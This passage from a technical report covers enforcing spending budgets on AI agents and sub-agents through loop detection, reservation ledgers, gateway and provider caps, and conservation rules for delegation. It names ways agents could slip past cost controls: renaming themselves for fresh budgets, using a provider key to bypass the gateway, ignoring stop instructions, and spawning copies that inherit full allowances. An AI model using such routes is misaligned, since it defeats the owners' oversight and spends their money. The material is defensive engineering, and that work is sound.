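There is some evidence that detecting loops works. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing DNA data whose model tended to repeat tool calls after finishing its task. When the program detected a repeat, it told the model to write a summary and stop. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 cases. The other two loops ran until they reached the limit on calls. In a simulation, a model that did not follow the instruction also ran to that limit, however many times the program repeated it. Because a model may not stop when told to, the program has to be able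 to enforce a hard cap by ending the run itself.

The opposite mistake is to stop an agent that has a good reason to repeat itself, such as one waiting for a long build to finish. Giving the agent a tool that waits for the build and returns when it finishes is better than raising the threshold. The agent then makes one call instead of hundreds, so the owner can keep the threshold low.

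## Charging for an action before it happens

A program that adds up costs after each model call can't stop a run exactly at its budget, because a call's cost depends partly on the length of the reply, which is unknown until the call returns. The program can count only the prompt's tokens beforehand.

Parallel calls add to the problem. If three agents request calls at the same moment when five cents are left, the program checks each request against the same five cents and allows all three. Three agents sharing a $20 budget, with a per-step limit of $0.50, can therefore spend almost $21.50. With *N* agents making one call each and a per-step limit of *L*, the total can exceed the budget by almost *NL*. For the tree of 1,093 agents described earlier, that is about $546 at the same $0.50 limit.

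*Token Budgets* includes a test of a single agent stuck in a retry loop with a spending cap of about half a cent. Two tools that counted dollars after each call, one of them the widely used gateway LiteLLM, both let the agent spend 168% of the cap with a Claude model. The percentage is high because the cap was barely larger than the price of a call. One extra ten-cent call would exceed a $20 budget by only 0.5%, but parallel calls and expensive actions are a bigger danger.

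### Reserve, confirm and cancel

The program could lock the balance until each call finishes, but then only one agent could work at a time. Setting aside the most that an action could cost avoids this. Besides the budget *B*, the ledger holds the amount spent, *S*, and the amount reserved, *R*. For each action, the program takes these steps:

1. **Reserve.** It works out the highest possible price, *m*. If *S* + *R* + *m* is at most *B*, it adds *m* to *R*. Otherwise the agent has to wait or stop.
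2. **Confirm.** When the action finishes at a cost of *c*, it subtracts *m* from *R* and adds *c* to *S*.
3. **Cancel.** If the action never started, it subtracts *m* from *R* and charges nothing.

As with a shared token bucket, the check and the addition in the first step must be one indivisible operation. *S* + *R* then never exceeds *B*, because a reservation is made only if it fits within the remaining budget, and a confirmation can't raise the sum as long as *c* is at most *m*. Spending therefore stays within the budget however many agents run at once.

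Here is the ledger near the end of a run with a $20 budget:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | $18.90 | $0.00 | $1.10 |
| Main agent reserves $0.50 | $18.90 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Reader reserves $0.50 | $18.90 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Tester asks for $0.50 and has to wait | $18.90 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Main agent's call costs $0.10 | $19.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Tester reserves $0.50 | $19.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
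| Reader's call fails before leaving the computer | $19.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Tester's call costs $0.12 | $19.12 | $0.00 | $0.88 |

The method comes from databases. In 1986, Patrick O'Neil proposed *escrow* for records that many transactions change at once, such as the number of items in stock. A transaction locks the record only long enough to set aside the quantity it may need, and gives the quantity back if it fails. Other transactions can use the rest in the meantime.

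A run with reservations usually stops with a little money left, because the remainder can't cover the worst-case cost of another call. The program can use some of it by limiting the length of the reply. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. A 40,000-token prompt costs 8 cents and a reply of at most 42,000 tokens costs up to 42 cents, so the call needs a $0.50 reservation. With only $0.20 free, the program can still allow the call if it limits the reply to 12,000 tokens. TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling the cost of agent runs, has a similar rule. A reply that is cut off may be useless, so the owner should also set a minimum for the reply limit.

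All the agents in a run have to share one ledger. In an early version of TokenOps, a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes, each with its own counter, so a $2 cap on the run let each agent spend $2, and every local check passed. Microsoft fixed this with a shared ledger, but reading it adds a network delay before every call. By default, TokenOps avoids the delay by checking a local copy and updating the shared ledger afterwards, which again allows some overspending. The strict mode, which reads the shared ledger before each call, is probably worth the delay for an agent whose calls take several seconds anyway.

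### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Cancelling a reservation is safe only if the action didn't happen. Suppose the coding agent orders a $12 server using its $30 purchase allowance, and the connection drops before the supplier answers. If the program cancels the reservation and the agent orders again, the company may end up with two servers and a ledger that records only one.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a layer of software between agents and their tools that deals with such cases. Before it contacts an outside service, it saves the intended action and the reservation to a database together. The reservation covers the *maximum usage envelope*. For a model call, that means one call plus the largest permitted number of prompt and reply tokens. Afterwards, the software settles the reservation according to what it can establish:

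- If the action certainly didn't start, it releases the reservation.
- If it has a measurement of what the action used, it charges that amount.
- If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum.

The software never treats a missing answer as proof that nothing happened, and after a crash it doesn't repeat an action whose outcome is unclear. In the example, it would charge the $12 and leave the agent $18. If the supplier lets customers look up an order by its reference number, and someone has set up the lookup in advance, the software can use it to find out what happened.

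The accounting can also fail after the server order has gone through, for instance because the database is unavailable. Zhang accepts that no ledger can undo a purchase, but the reservation stays open until the software recovers, so the agent cannot spend the $12. A ledger that recorded only completed purchases would have no trace of the order.

If a broken connection cancelled the charge, an agent could get free calls by disconnecting before the final usage figure arrived. Charging the maximum also prevents this, but it overcharges an honest agent on a bad network. Ten model calls with no final usage figure would take $5 from the $20 budget, although they cost about $1 at average prices. The owner can return the difference after checking the provider's bill.

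Agent libOS counts calls and tokens, not money. It also counts a call and its automatic retries as one call, so an owner who wants a dollar cap has to reserve enough to cover every attempt.

### A budget that the compiler won't copy

A reservation scheme works only if programmers use it correctly everywhere. Khan tried to enforce this with a small library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Code can use each budget at most once. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a smaller one, and delegating splits it in two. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after giving it away.

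Khan compared this with ordinary counters in a test where three sub-agents called a Claude model at the same time. Each version ran 30 times. Amounts are in thousandths of a cent:

| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Average spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
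| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unlocked counter overshot the cap every time because all three sub-agents passed the check before any of them had recorded a cost. The other versions never overshot, but most of those results are weak evidence that they prevent it. At a cap of 60, each sub-agent in the split version had 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none of them made a call. At a cap of 100, three calls costing 69 in total could not have overshot under any scheme. The locked Rust counter had a much shorter prompt, so three of its calls would have cost only 3. Only the ordinary locked Python counter made calls under a cap that the unlocked one would have broken.

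The 30 trials also provide little more evidence than one would, because Khan set the model to vary its replies as little as possible. The test clearly shows how the race happens, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

With a single agent there is no race, and a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did as well as the Rust library, with no overshoots in 30 trials. The Rust compiler adds protection against forgetting the lock. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This protection is useful in a large program that many people edit, because one careless change can remove a lock without any test failing.

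The compiler doesn't prove that spending stays under the cap, which depends on the estimates and on the provider's usage reports. Code with permission to create budgets can create another one, and the guarantee covers only one process. Khan leaves open whether the compiled program keeps every property of the source code. None of the 21 frameworks in the incident catalogue is written in Rust.

### What a safe estimate costs

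If an action can cost more than the amount reserved for it, spending can exceed the budget even with perfect bookkeeping. Khan found this with a simplified Python version of the library. Its estimates left out part of what the provider charges for when an agent uses tools, and spending ended at 168% of the cap with one provider and 153% with another.

The library's default estimate is deliberately high. It assumes that a prompt has as many tokens as bytes, although a token of English text averages about four bytes, and that the reply will be as long as its limit permits. For Anthropic's models, it adds a safety factor of two, since complicated tool descriptions produced up to 1.88 times as many tokens as the unadjusted estimate. Khan says the default reserves four to six times the actual cost, and compares it with two alternatives:

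| Estimate | Reservation divided by actual cost | Extra delay per call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default, from length in bytes | 6.2 on average, 2.5 at the median | Almost none |
| Adaptive | 2.1 at the median | Almost none |
| Exact token count | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The default's average and median differ because a minority of calls have very large reservations. Even with an exact count of the prompt, the length of the reply is unknown, so calls with a high reply limit may still need a reservation well above their cost.

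Over-reserving doesn't raise the bill, but it makes agents wait for each other and leaves more of the budget unspent. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks, and the library refused the other 18 with almost a fifth of the money left. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average but needed a reservation of about one cent, slightly more than the amount left.

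Exact counts would add three to six minutes over the coding agent's 200 steps, which hardly matters in a run of an hour and forty minutes. A program could also use the rough estimate while plenty of money is left and switch to exact counts near the end.

Hidden reasoning is harder to handle. Some models write long internal reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills for it even though the user doesn't see it. Khan estimates that the hidden part is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. The limit on the reply may not cover these tokens, in which case the charge can exceed the calculated maximum. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a program would reserve one cent for a 1,000-token answer, but 50,000 tokens of reasoning would add 50 cents.

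To cover reasoning tokens, a system can limit them with the provider's own setting and reserve enough for the full limit. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation. Khan found that reservations for calls with extended reasoning were 12 to 40 times the actual cost, so a budget that allows many such calls at once has to be much larger than the expected bill.

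### Usage that never reaches the ledger

When a call finishes, the program normally takes the call's cost from the provider's usage report. If the report understates usage, the ledger returns too much of the reservation. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or incorrect usage figures and simulates under-reporting in 1,000 sessions with a two-cent cap. With correct reports, no session exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the average excess was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average.

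Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every three calls reduced that 138% to 23%, although 593 sessions still went over. Frequent comparison limits the damage from bad reports, but only if the bill arrives quickly. An owner who doesn't trust the reports can also charge every reservation in full and give up the refunds.

Usage can also go unrecorded when a program measures it only at intervals. In 2007, Dan Tsafrir, Yoav Etsion and Dror Feitelson described this flaw in most major operating systems. The system charged whichever program was running at each clock tick. A program that ran only between ticks could use most of the processor while appearing to use none, and the scheduler gave it priority because its recorded usage was low. They fixed the flaw in Linux by measuring exactly how long each program ran, which added negligible overhead.

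The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose a monitor checks once a minute which sub-agents are running and charges each one for a minute. A sub-agent that starts and finishes between two checks is never charged, so splitting work into very short sub-agents would hide it, even unintentionally. Checking at random times would give the right average over a long run, but it can't enforce a hard cap on a short one. The program should write to the ledger whenever a sub-agent or a paid action starts or finishes.

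### In the program, at a gateway or at the provider

An owner can enforce a budget in the program that runs the agent, in a *gateway*, or at the provider. A gateway is a server that receives model calls from many programs and passes them on to providers.

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | It can reserve money for each step and sub-agent of a run | Code outside the program can spend without it |
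| Gateway | One cap can cover several programs and providers | It often can't tell which calls belong to the same run |
| Provider | Software on the owner's side can't bypass the cap | It covers only that provider's services, and updates may lag |

Microsoft argues that gateways usually track costs by access key when they should track them by run, because one run may use several keys and providers. Attaching a run number to every call fixes this, as long as the agent can't choose the number.

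Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that can give each value of a label, such as an agent's name, a separate budget. If agents wrote their own labels, any of them could get a fresh budget by changing its name. The owner can have the gateway take the label from a verified login instead, and add a rule with no labels that caps everyone's combined spending. The agent also shouldn't have the provider's key, because it could then bypass the gateway.

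Cloudflare checks each request against the limits before sending it on, but records the cost only when the request finishes. It warns that a burst of parallel requests can exceed the limit, as in the example of the three agents at the start of this section. It also estimates costs from token counts and listed prices. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* explains that its gateway also enforces developers' caps using its own cost estimate, which may differ from the provider's bill.

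Budget checks in the program, at the gateway and at the provider work best together. Reservations in the program keep a normal run close to its budget, and a cap at the gateway or provider limits the loss if the program has a bug. That cap can be less exact, but it should be outside the agent's control.

### Alerts and hard caps

For years, cloud customers who wanted a hard cap on spending often had only alerts. When Google Cloud announced plans for caps, it acknowledged that traditional tools usually warn managers without stopping spending. Some companies had built their own cut-offs, for example by detaching the payment method from a project.

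That changed in 2026. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap on one service in one project. The service can be the Gemini API, Google's agent platform or either of two services for running code. Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, then pauses new use of the service. Requests already in progress finish, and customers pay for any excess that builds up while costs are still being reported. Google therefore advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit.

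A five-minute delay would cost more than $4,000 at the pace of the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour. Google's cap also won't trigger again that month if someone lifts it by hand without raising the amount, so lifting it for an urgent fix can leave the service uncapped for weeks.

AWS has begun offering a monthly limit for a whole project, initially to a small group of customers. AWS stops all the resources in a project that reaches its limit. OpenAI has hard limits for organisations, projects and individual keys (*Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*). Its API rejects requests over the limit, although a little extra usage can get through first (*Spend limits*). Anthropic also rejects requests once an organisation or workspace reaches a limit it has set for itself. For developers using its gateway, Anthropic gives the example of a $500 monthly cap per person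 and a tighter $100 daily cap for contractors.

An owner has to check what a setting currently does, because the same name can refer to an alert or a cap. Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's promise to reject requests once a project reached its monthly limit. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the project budget as a soft threshold that lets requests continue. Torii, which sells software for managing companies' subscriptions, says OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July.

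In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that hard caps should be the default and that customers should have to tick a clear box to remove them. Agents make it easy to start services that cost money, and Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

The main argument against this is that a cap can take a working service offline. *The Sky’s the Limit* (2023), a discussion of spending limits on AWS, points out that outside events can cause surges in legitimate traffic. An attacker could also trigger the cap on purpose, as with a shared circuit breaker. This risk is a reason to give each user a separate, smaller limit.

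AWS calls reaching a limit disruptive and recommends its limits mainly for experiments and learning. It deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. One optional control, which acts about four days before the project would reach its limit, can delete a customised AI model, which the customer then has to retrain. Because these measures can do permanent damage, the owner should check what "pause" means for each resource.

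Willison's default seems right for agents, because most of their work can wait until someone raises the cap. It is less clearly right for an online shop that loses customers every minute it is down. The company in the coding example could give its agents a separate project and key with a hard cap, and rely on alerts and a much higher cap for the shop. The shop would then stay open even if the agents used up their budget overnight.

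## Dividing one budget among agents and sub-agents

A hard cap on a project limits the agents' total spending, but one agent can still use up the money the others need. The owner may also want to know in advance how much a sub-agent, and everything it starts, could cost. Dividing the budget deals with both problems, as long as the shares never add up to more than the total.

### The conservation rule

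Let *B* be an agent's budget and *c* the amount it spends on its own model calls and tools. Suppose it gives budgets *B*₁, …, *B*ₖ to its children, the sub-agents it starts directly. The conservation rule is

*c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*.

If every agent follows this rule, the whole tree stays within the top agent's budget. The proof is by induction. An agent without children spends only *c*, which is at most *B*. If an agent has children, and each child and its descendants together stay within that child's budget, then the agent and all its descendants spend at most *c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ, which is at most *B*. Repeating this step level by level proves the result for the top agent, so a tree with a $20 budget spends at most $20 whether it has three agents or 1,093.

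The term *c* is easy to leave out. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) shows where the proof fails without it. If only the children's budgets have to fit within *B*, an agent can hand out all of *B* and spend another *B* itself. This can happen at every level, so with $20 at the top and six levels of sub-agents below, the seven levels could spend $20 each, or $140 in total.

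In an example from the same paper, the top agent has 30 steps and 100 calls. Its three children get 15, 5 and 10 steps, and 50, 15 and 35 calls, which uses up both allowances. Under the full rule, the top agent couldn't take a single step, even to read its children's results. An owner should therefore set aside the parent's share first.

Talluri and colleagues check the rule before the first model call by adding up the planned budgets across the tree. This catches a plan that breaks the rule before it costs anything. But their proof assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. If costs vary, the proof guarantees a limit only on average spending, so a program that needs a hard limit should reserve the maximum price of each call, as the previous section described.

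The rule applies separately to dollars, tokens, emails and deletions. Elapsed time is different, because two sub-agents working in parallel for an hour use only one hour of the parent agent's time. A later section describes a similar way to divide the probability of harm.

### Checking every ledger on the path

A program can enforce the rule by moving money from the parent's ledger to the child's. Alternatively, it can give each agent a cap and record each charge in the agent's ledger and every ledger above it, up to the owner's. An action goes ahead only if all these ledgers have room for it. The children's caps can add up to more than the parent's cap, because the parent's ledger still limits the total.

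Suppose the company allows $30 a night for all its agents. The workflow that moves the shop to the new library has a cap of $20, and so does another workflow that fixes bugs. Within the first workflow, the testing agent has a cap of $8. The table shows how much each ledger has left:

| Event | Tester | Workflow | Company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Late in the night | $1.90 | $7.50 | $0.80 |
| Tester reserves $0.50 | $1.40 | $7.00 | $0.30 |
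| Tester's call costs $0.10 | $1.80 | $7.40 | $0.70 |
| A bug-fixing agent reserves $0.50 | $1.80 | $7.40 | $0.20 |
| Tester asks for $0.50 and has to wait | $1.80 | $7.40 | $0.20 |

The tester has to wait because the company's ledger has only 20 cents left, although the other two ledgers have plenty. The program must deduct the price from all three ledgers or from none, as with the coding agent's minute, day and whole-run limits.

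Every agent action now involves the company's ledger, but agents act slowly enough for this to be practical. Even the tree of 1,093 agents, each taking a step every 90 seconds, would start only about twelve steps a second.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, uses both methods. The program reserves a sub-agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget and also debits each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent. It has to take these payments out of the reserved part, or it would charge the parent twice. A person must sign for each new sub-agent, and the tree can be at most five levels deep. Requests for approval always go to that person, so a compromised parent agent can't approve its child's spending.

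### Four ways to divide the money

Suppose the main coding agent keeps $8 of its $20 and leaves $12 for the reading agent and the testing agent. The reader turns out to need $1 and the tester $10. The owner could divide the $12 in several ways:

- **Fixed partition:** the reader gets $4 and the tester $8.
- **Shared pool:** both draw on the same $12.
- **Guarantees with borrowing:** the reader is sure of $1 and the tester of $5. Either can draw on the other $6, up to a total of $4 for the reader and $11 for the tester.
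- **Partition with returns:** the reader gets $4 and the tester $8, but an agent that finishes gives back what it didn't spend.

| Design | Does the tester get its $10? | What is wasted | Who can starve whom | Most a faulty reader can take |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Fixed partition | No, it stops at $8 | Anything an agent doesn't spend | Nobody | $4 |
| Shared pool | Yes | Nothing | Either agent can starve the other | $12 |
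| Guarantees with borrowing | Yes | Guarantees that nobody uses | Either can use up much of the shared part, but not the other's guarantee | $4 |
| Partition with returns | Yes, if the reader finishes first | Money held by agents that are slow or stuck | Nobody loses its original share | $4, plus anything the tester returns |

A shared pool is fine when the agents are reliable and their needs are hard to predict. Docker's named budgets are shared pools. A fixed partition is better for a sub-agent that reads untrusted web pages, since the owner can choose the most it can lose. But a fixed partition works poorly when nobody knows how many sub-agents there will be. An owner who divides $20 equally among twenty possible agents gives each $1, even if only three start.

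Guarantees with borrowing are a good compromise for most runs. In the example, a faulty reader that took its full $4 would still leave the tester $8.

### Borrowing capacity and borrowing money

Network engineers worked out rules for borrowing in the 1990s. *Link-sharing and Resource Management Models for Packet Networks* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1995) describes *class-based queuing*, which divides a link's bandwidth among a tree of traffic classes. Three agencies might get 50%, 40% and 10% of the bandwidth, and each might divide its share among several types of traffic.

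A class can always send while it is within its share. Once over its share, it can continue only by borrowing from an ancestor that is within its own share, and only if no class at a lower level than that ancestor is waiting for capacity it is entitled to. An administrator can also make a class *bounded*, so that it can't borrow, or *isolated*, so that it neither borrows nor lends.

Checking the whole tree takes work, so Floyd and Jacobson also tried checking only a class's ancestors. But after an agency has been quiet for a while, this shortcut can let one of its classes send a large burst on the agency's unused share while another class in the same agency waits.

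Linux has a similar scheme called the hierarchical token bucket. According to its manual, Devera's *tc-htb(8)* (2002), each class has a guaranteed rate and a ceiling, which is the most it can send when its parent has spare capacity. The ceiling equals the guaranteed rate unless the administrator raises it, so by default a class can't borrow its parent's spare capacity. That would be a sensible default for agents too.

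According to a guide from the Linux Documentation Project, the scheme enforces limits only at the bottom of the tree, and the higher classes only guide borrowing. If an administrator guarantees the children more than the parent has, the parent's limit does not stop them from using it. A hard cap on money therefore needs a check at every level. Higher classes in this scheme also send no packets of their own, but a parent agent does spend money itself, so its spending needs a separate ledger at the bottom of the tree.

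Bennett and Zhang (1997), in *Hierarchical Packet Fair Queueing Algorithms*, extended fair queuing to trees. In their example, branch A has 80% of a link and branch B has 20%. Within A, A1 gets 75% of the link and A2 gets 5%. When A1 is idle, A2 gets the whole 80%, because unused capacity stays within the branch. In an ordinary fair queue with the same weights, A2 would get 20% and B would get 80%. When A1 starts sending again, A2 drops to 5% and each of its packets takes sixteen times as long, while B's share stays at 20%. An agent in A2's position can count only on its guaranteed 5%.

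These rules work well for rate limits but not for cumulative budgets. Capacity that nobody uses this second is lost anyway, and A1 gets its full share back as soon as it needs it. But if the tester borrows and spends the reader's guaranteed $1, the reader can't get it back. The program should lend only money that it hasn't guaranteed to any agent, or that an agent left unspent when it finished.

### Agent Contracts

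In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) tested some of these ideas with language models. A contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, time limit, success criteria and budget for each resource. The agents together may not exceed the total budget, and an agent that delegates may not give its sub-agents more than its own budget.

As stated, the delegation rule omits the parent's own spending. Ye and Tan also recommend holding a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total, for coordination and unexpected use. Capping the parent's spending at this reserve fixes the omission.

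After setting aside a reserve, a system can divide the rest of its budget equally among agents or in proportion to the expected difficulty of their jobs. The agents can also request budgets from a coordinator, which caps the requests so that no agent claims too much. If the total is $20 and the reserve is $3, an equal division among three agents gives each about $5.67. If one job looks twice as hard as each of the others, the proportional method gives $8.50, $4.25 and $4.25.

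When an agent finishes, its unused money goes into a common pool with the reserve. If the other agents can spend the whole pool, the parent may not have enough left for the final step of combining their results, so keeping the parent's share separate is safer.

In the first experiment, one agent wrote Python code and another ran tests and either approved the code or asked for changes. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without:

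| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Rounds of revision allowed | 3 | 6 |
| Average rounds used | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Average tokens | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract reduced token use by 90%. It also made token use more predictable, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens instead of 73,000. The agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with a contract and 58,000 without one.

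The token limit itself probably had little to do with the savings. Even without a contract, the average run used less than 50,000 tokens, and runs with a contract averaged 7% of the limit. The agents with a contract were also allowed half as many rounds, and their prompts told them how much budget they had left. Fewer calls account for a factor of two, and shorter calls, at about 770 tokens each instead of 3,800, account for the other factor of five. The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of allowing fewer rounds.

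Of the 70 problems, the agents solved 37 with a contract and 42 without. If contracts made no difference to success, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time (*p* = 0.13). This is weak evidence that contracts reduce success, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points.

The second experiment is more relevant to delegation. Three agents researched, analysed and wrote up each of 50 topics with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule. The program enforced this rule when it divided the budget, so the result shows that the check worked, but not that every agent stayed within its share.

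One agent had a share of 40,000 tokens but used 56,000 before the program stopped it. The program could count a model call's tokens only after the call, and it checked the budget only between actions, so the agent's last action must have used more than 16,000 tokens. If all three agents had exceeded their shares by the same 40%, they would have used 140,000 tokens, even though their shares added up to 100,000. Conservation therefore keeps total use within the budget only when it is combined with reservations.

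The quality of the write-ups also varied much less with contracts, with a standard deviation of 1.75 instead of 9.07. Much of that difference came from one very poor run without a contract. With that run excluded, the variance was still lower with contracts, but only by a factor of 1.4.

### Returning money too early

Taking unused money back from an agent is safe only if the agent can no longer spend it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments. The main agent assigns one each to workers A and B, and B makes its payment. A sends its payment request too, but the reply gets lost. The main agent assumes A has failed and reassigns A's payment to B, which pays again. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments in total.

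As with the $12 server order in the previous section, a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed, so the money for A's payment has to stay reserved. The program can return that money only once the receiving service confirms that the payment didn't happen and blocks the request from going through later.

When two groups of agents share a budget and lose contact with each other, both may spend the same last dollar. Zhu and Wang prove that each group can safely keep spending only money that was reserved for it before they lost contact. A company with agents in two data centres could therefore give each centre a fixed share of the budget and let all the agents in that centre draw on it.

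The same money can also be counted twice when branches of a run merge. Suppose two agents pass their work to a reviewer, and each also passes on the same $5 allowance. If the program adds the allowances together, the reviewer gets $10. The program can prevent this by giving each allowance a unique number and counting each number only once.

Zhu and Wang tested their method with crashes, repeated messages, lost connections and late payments, and it stayed within the budget each time. Their tests also caught a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout.

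### Negative and unlimited budgets

Concordat, a Python library that restricts which tools an agent can use at each stage of a job, also splits the budget when one agent hands work to another. Sikaroudi (2026) reports in *Concordat* that version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If a parent agent with $20 gave a child agent −$10, the subtraction would leave the parent with $30.

The conservation rule alone doesn't catch negative budgets. Budgets of $30 and −$10 add up to $20, but total spending can reach $30 because the second agent can't spend a negative amount. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. It also fixes a fault in which the program kept running an agent that had used up its dollar budget.

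Concordat also requires a child to have a limit on any resource that is limited for its parent. Without this check, if a program treats a missing limit as unlimited, a parent could give its child an unlimited budget just by leaving out a field.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Some agents can start modified copies of themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full allowance, the pair can spend 200 units. If each new agent does the same, the total doubles every round and passes 100,000 units after ten rounds. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each one stays within its own allowance.

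A rollback can restore budget that the agent has already spent. Suppose the coding agent has spent $15 of its $20 when the owner restores a backup from the start of the run. If the backup includes the ledger, the agent's budget resets to $20 and it can spend $35 in total. Docker's counters have a similar weakness, since they return to zero when the server restarts.

The solution is to keep the ledger outside the agent and never restore it along with the agent's files. When an agent makes copies, the program should divide the remaining budget among them. It should also cut off the old agent in the same operation that activates the new ones, or the old and new agents could all spend the money for a while.

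In one test by Zhu and Wang, an agent had used 90 of its 100 tokens before the program replaced it. The program let the new agent use the remaining 10 and refused anything more. Zhu and Wang also stopped the program at 16 points during a handover. After every restart, exactly one of the two agents was active.

The paper compares its full method with several simpler rules on 32 test cases. Limiting each agent separately gave the right answer in 29 cases but didn't catch budgets being copied. The full method got all 32 right, but the researchers designed the cases around the problems it addresses, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program does what they intended.

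### Work that nobody pays for

A parent agent's ledger can be correct and still miss work that a shared service does for its sub-agents. In 2019, Xing Gao and colleagues described this problem in Linux control groups, which limit how much of a computer's resources a set of programs can use. New programs inherit the limits of the program that started them. But some requests make other parts of the system do work, and Linux did not always count that work toward the requesting group's limits. In the researchers' experiments, a group could use up to 200 times its processor limit.

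Agents often use shared services, such as a search tool that calls a language model to summarise its results. If that tool has its own API key, the provider bills the tool's account. A testing agent that makes 500 searches at four cents each adds $20 to that account, but none of it appears in the agent's ledger.

To fix this, the service can require a verified run number with every request and reserve the cost in that run's ledger before starting work. Some background work, such as updating a search index, doesn't belong to any run and needs a small budget of its own. The owner can also compare the provider's total bill with the ledgers' total. A persistent gap means some work is missing from the ledgers.

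### Many agents drawing on one pool

A cap on each agent doesn't protect a shared pool if anyone can add more agents. Twenty new agents can empty a $100 pool even if each is capped at $5. Inside a single run, the conservation rule prevents this because a parent has to fund new sub-agents from its own budget, so adding more of them doesn't increase the total they can spend.

A budget is harder to divide among outsiders because one person can hold many accounts. If a company runs a free support agent and allows each customer account 50 cents of model calls a day from a shared budget of $500, someone with 1,000 accounts could use up the whole budget.

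Pierre Tholoniat and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in Big Bird (2025), a system that manages privacy budgets in web browsers. A privacy budget limits how much advertising reports can reveal about a user, and many websites draw on the same one. Big Bird gives each site a quota, but an attacker can register many sites, so it also limits how many new sites can start using the budget after a single user action, such as a click. The attacker would then need many real user actions to drain the budget.

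The company could likewise open a new allowance only for customers who have bought something, and reserve part of the $500 for existing customers. A rush of honest new customers might still use up the rest, and some of them would then have to wait.

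## Limiting irreversible effects across many agents

A budget that counts actions treats them all as equal. Suppose a company allows its purchasing agents 100 orders a day. A draft order that an agent cancels an hour later counts the same as a signed five-year contract, although the draft costs nothing and the contract could cost $200,000. A limit low enough to be safe for contracts would stop routine work, but one high enough for drafts would allow a hundred contracts a day.

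Adding up the value of the orders is better but can still misstate the amount at risk. If a supplier takes back unused stock for a 5% fee, a $50,000 order puts $2,500 at risk. A $50,000 transfer to a fraudster probably puts the full amount at risk.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those for which no compensation exists. A better model can't avoid the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. The classes don't reflect the size of that cost, so the same class may include one action that costs $1 to put right and another that costs $10,000.

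In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call has a score from 0 to 1, and when an agent's total reaches its budget, it must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In one example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and 25 together, so they can't all use their full allowance. The weakness is that scores stop at 1, so a $5 million mistake can count a thousand times as much as a $5,000 one only if the smaller one scores 0.001 or less.

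### Charging for the loss that remains

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) measures actions by their *residual loss*, what the owner has still lost after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery within a set period. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so the ledger charges a high quantile of it. With a 95% quantile, the loss should exceed the charge in no more than 5% of cases.

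In the main example, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but in the worst 5% of cases it loses more than 52%. A $10,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $2,500 and a charge of $5,200. For harms that are hard to express in dollars, such as leaked data, the owner can keep separate budgets.

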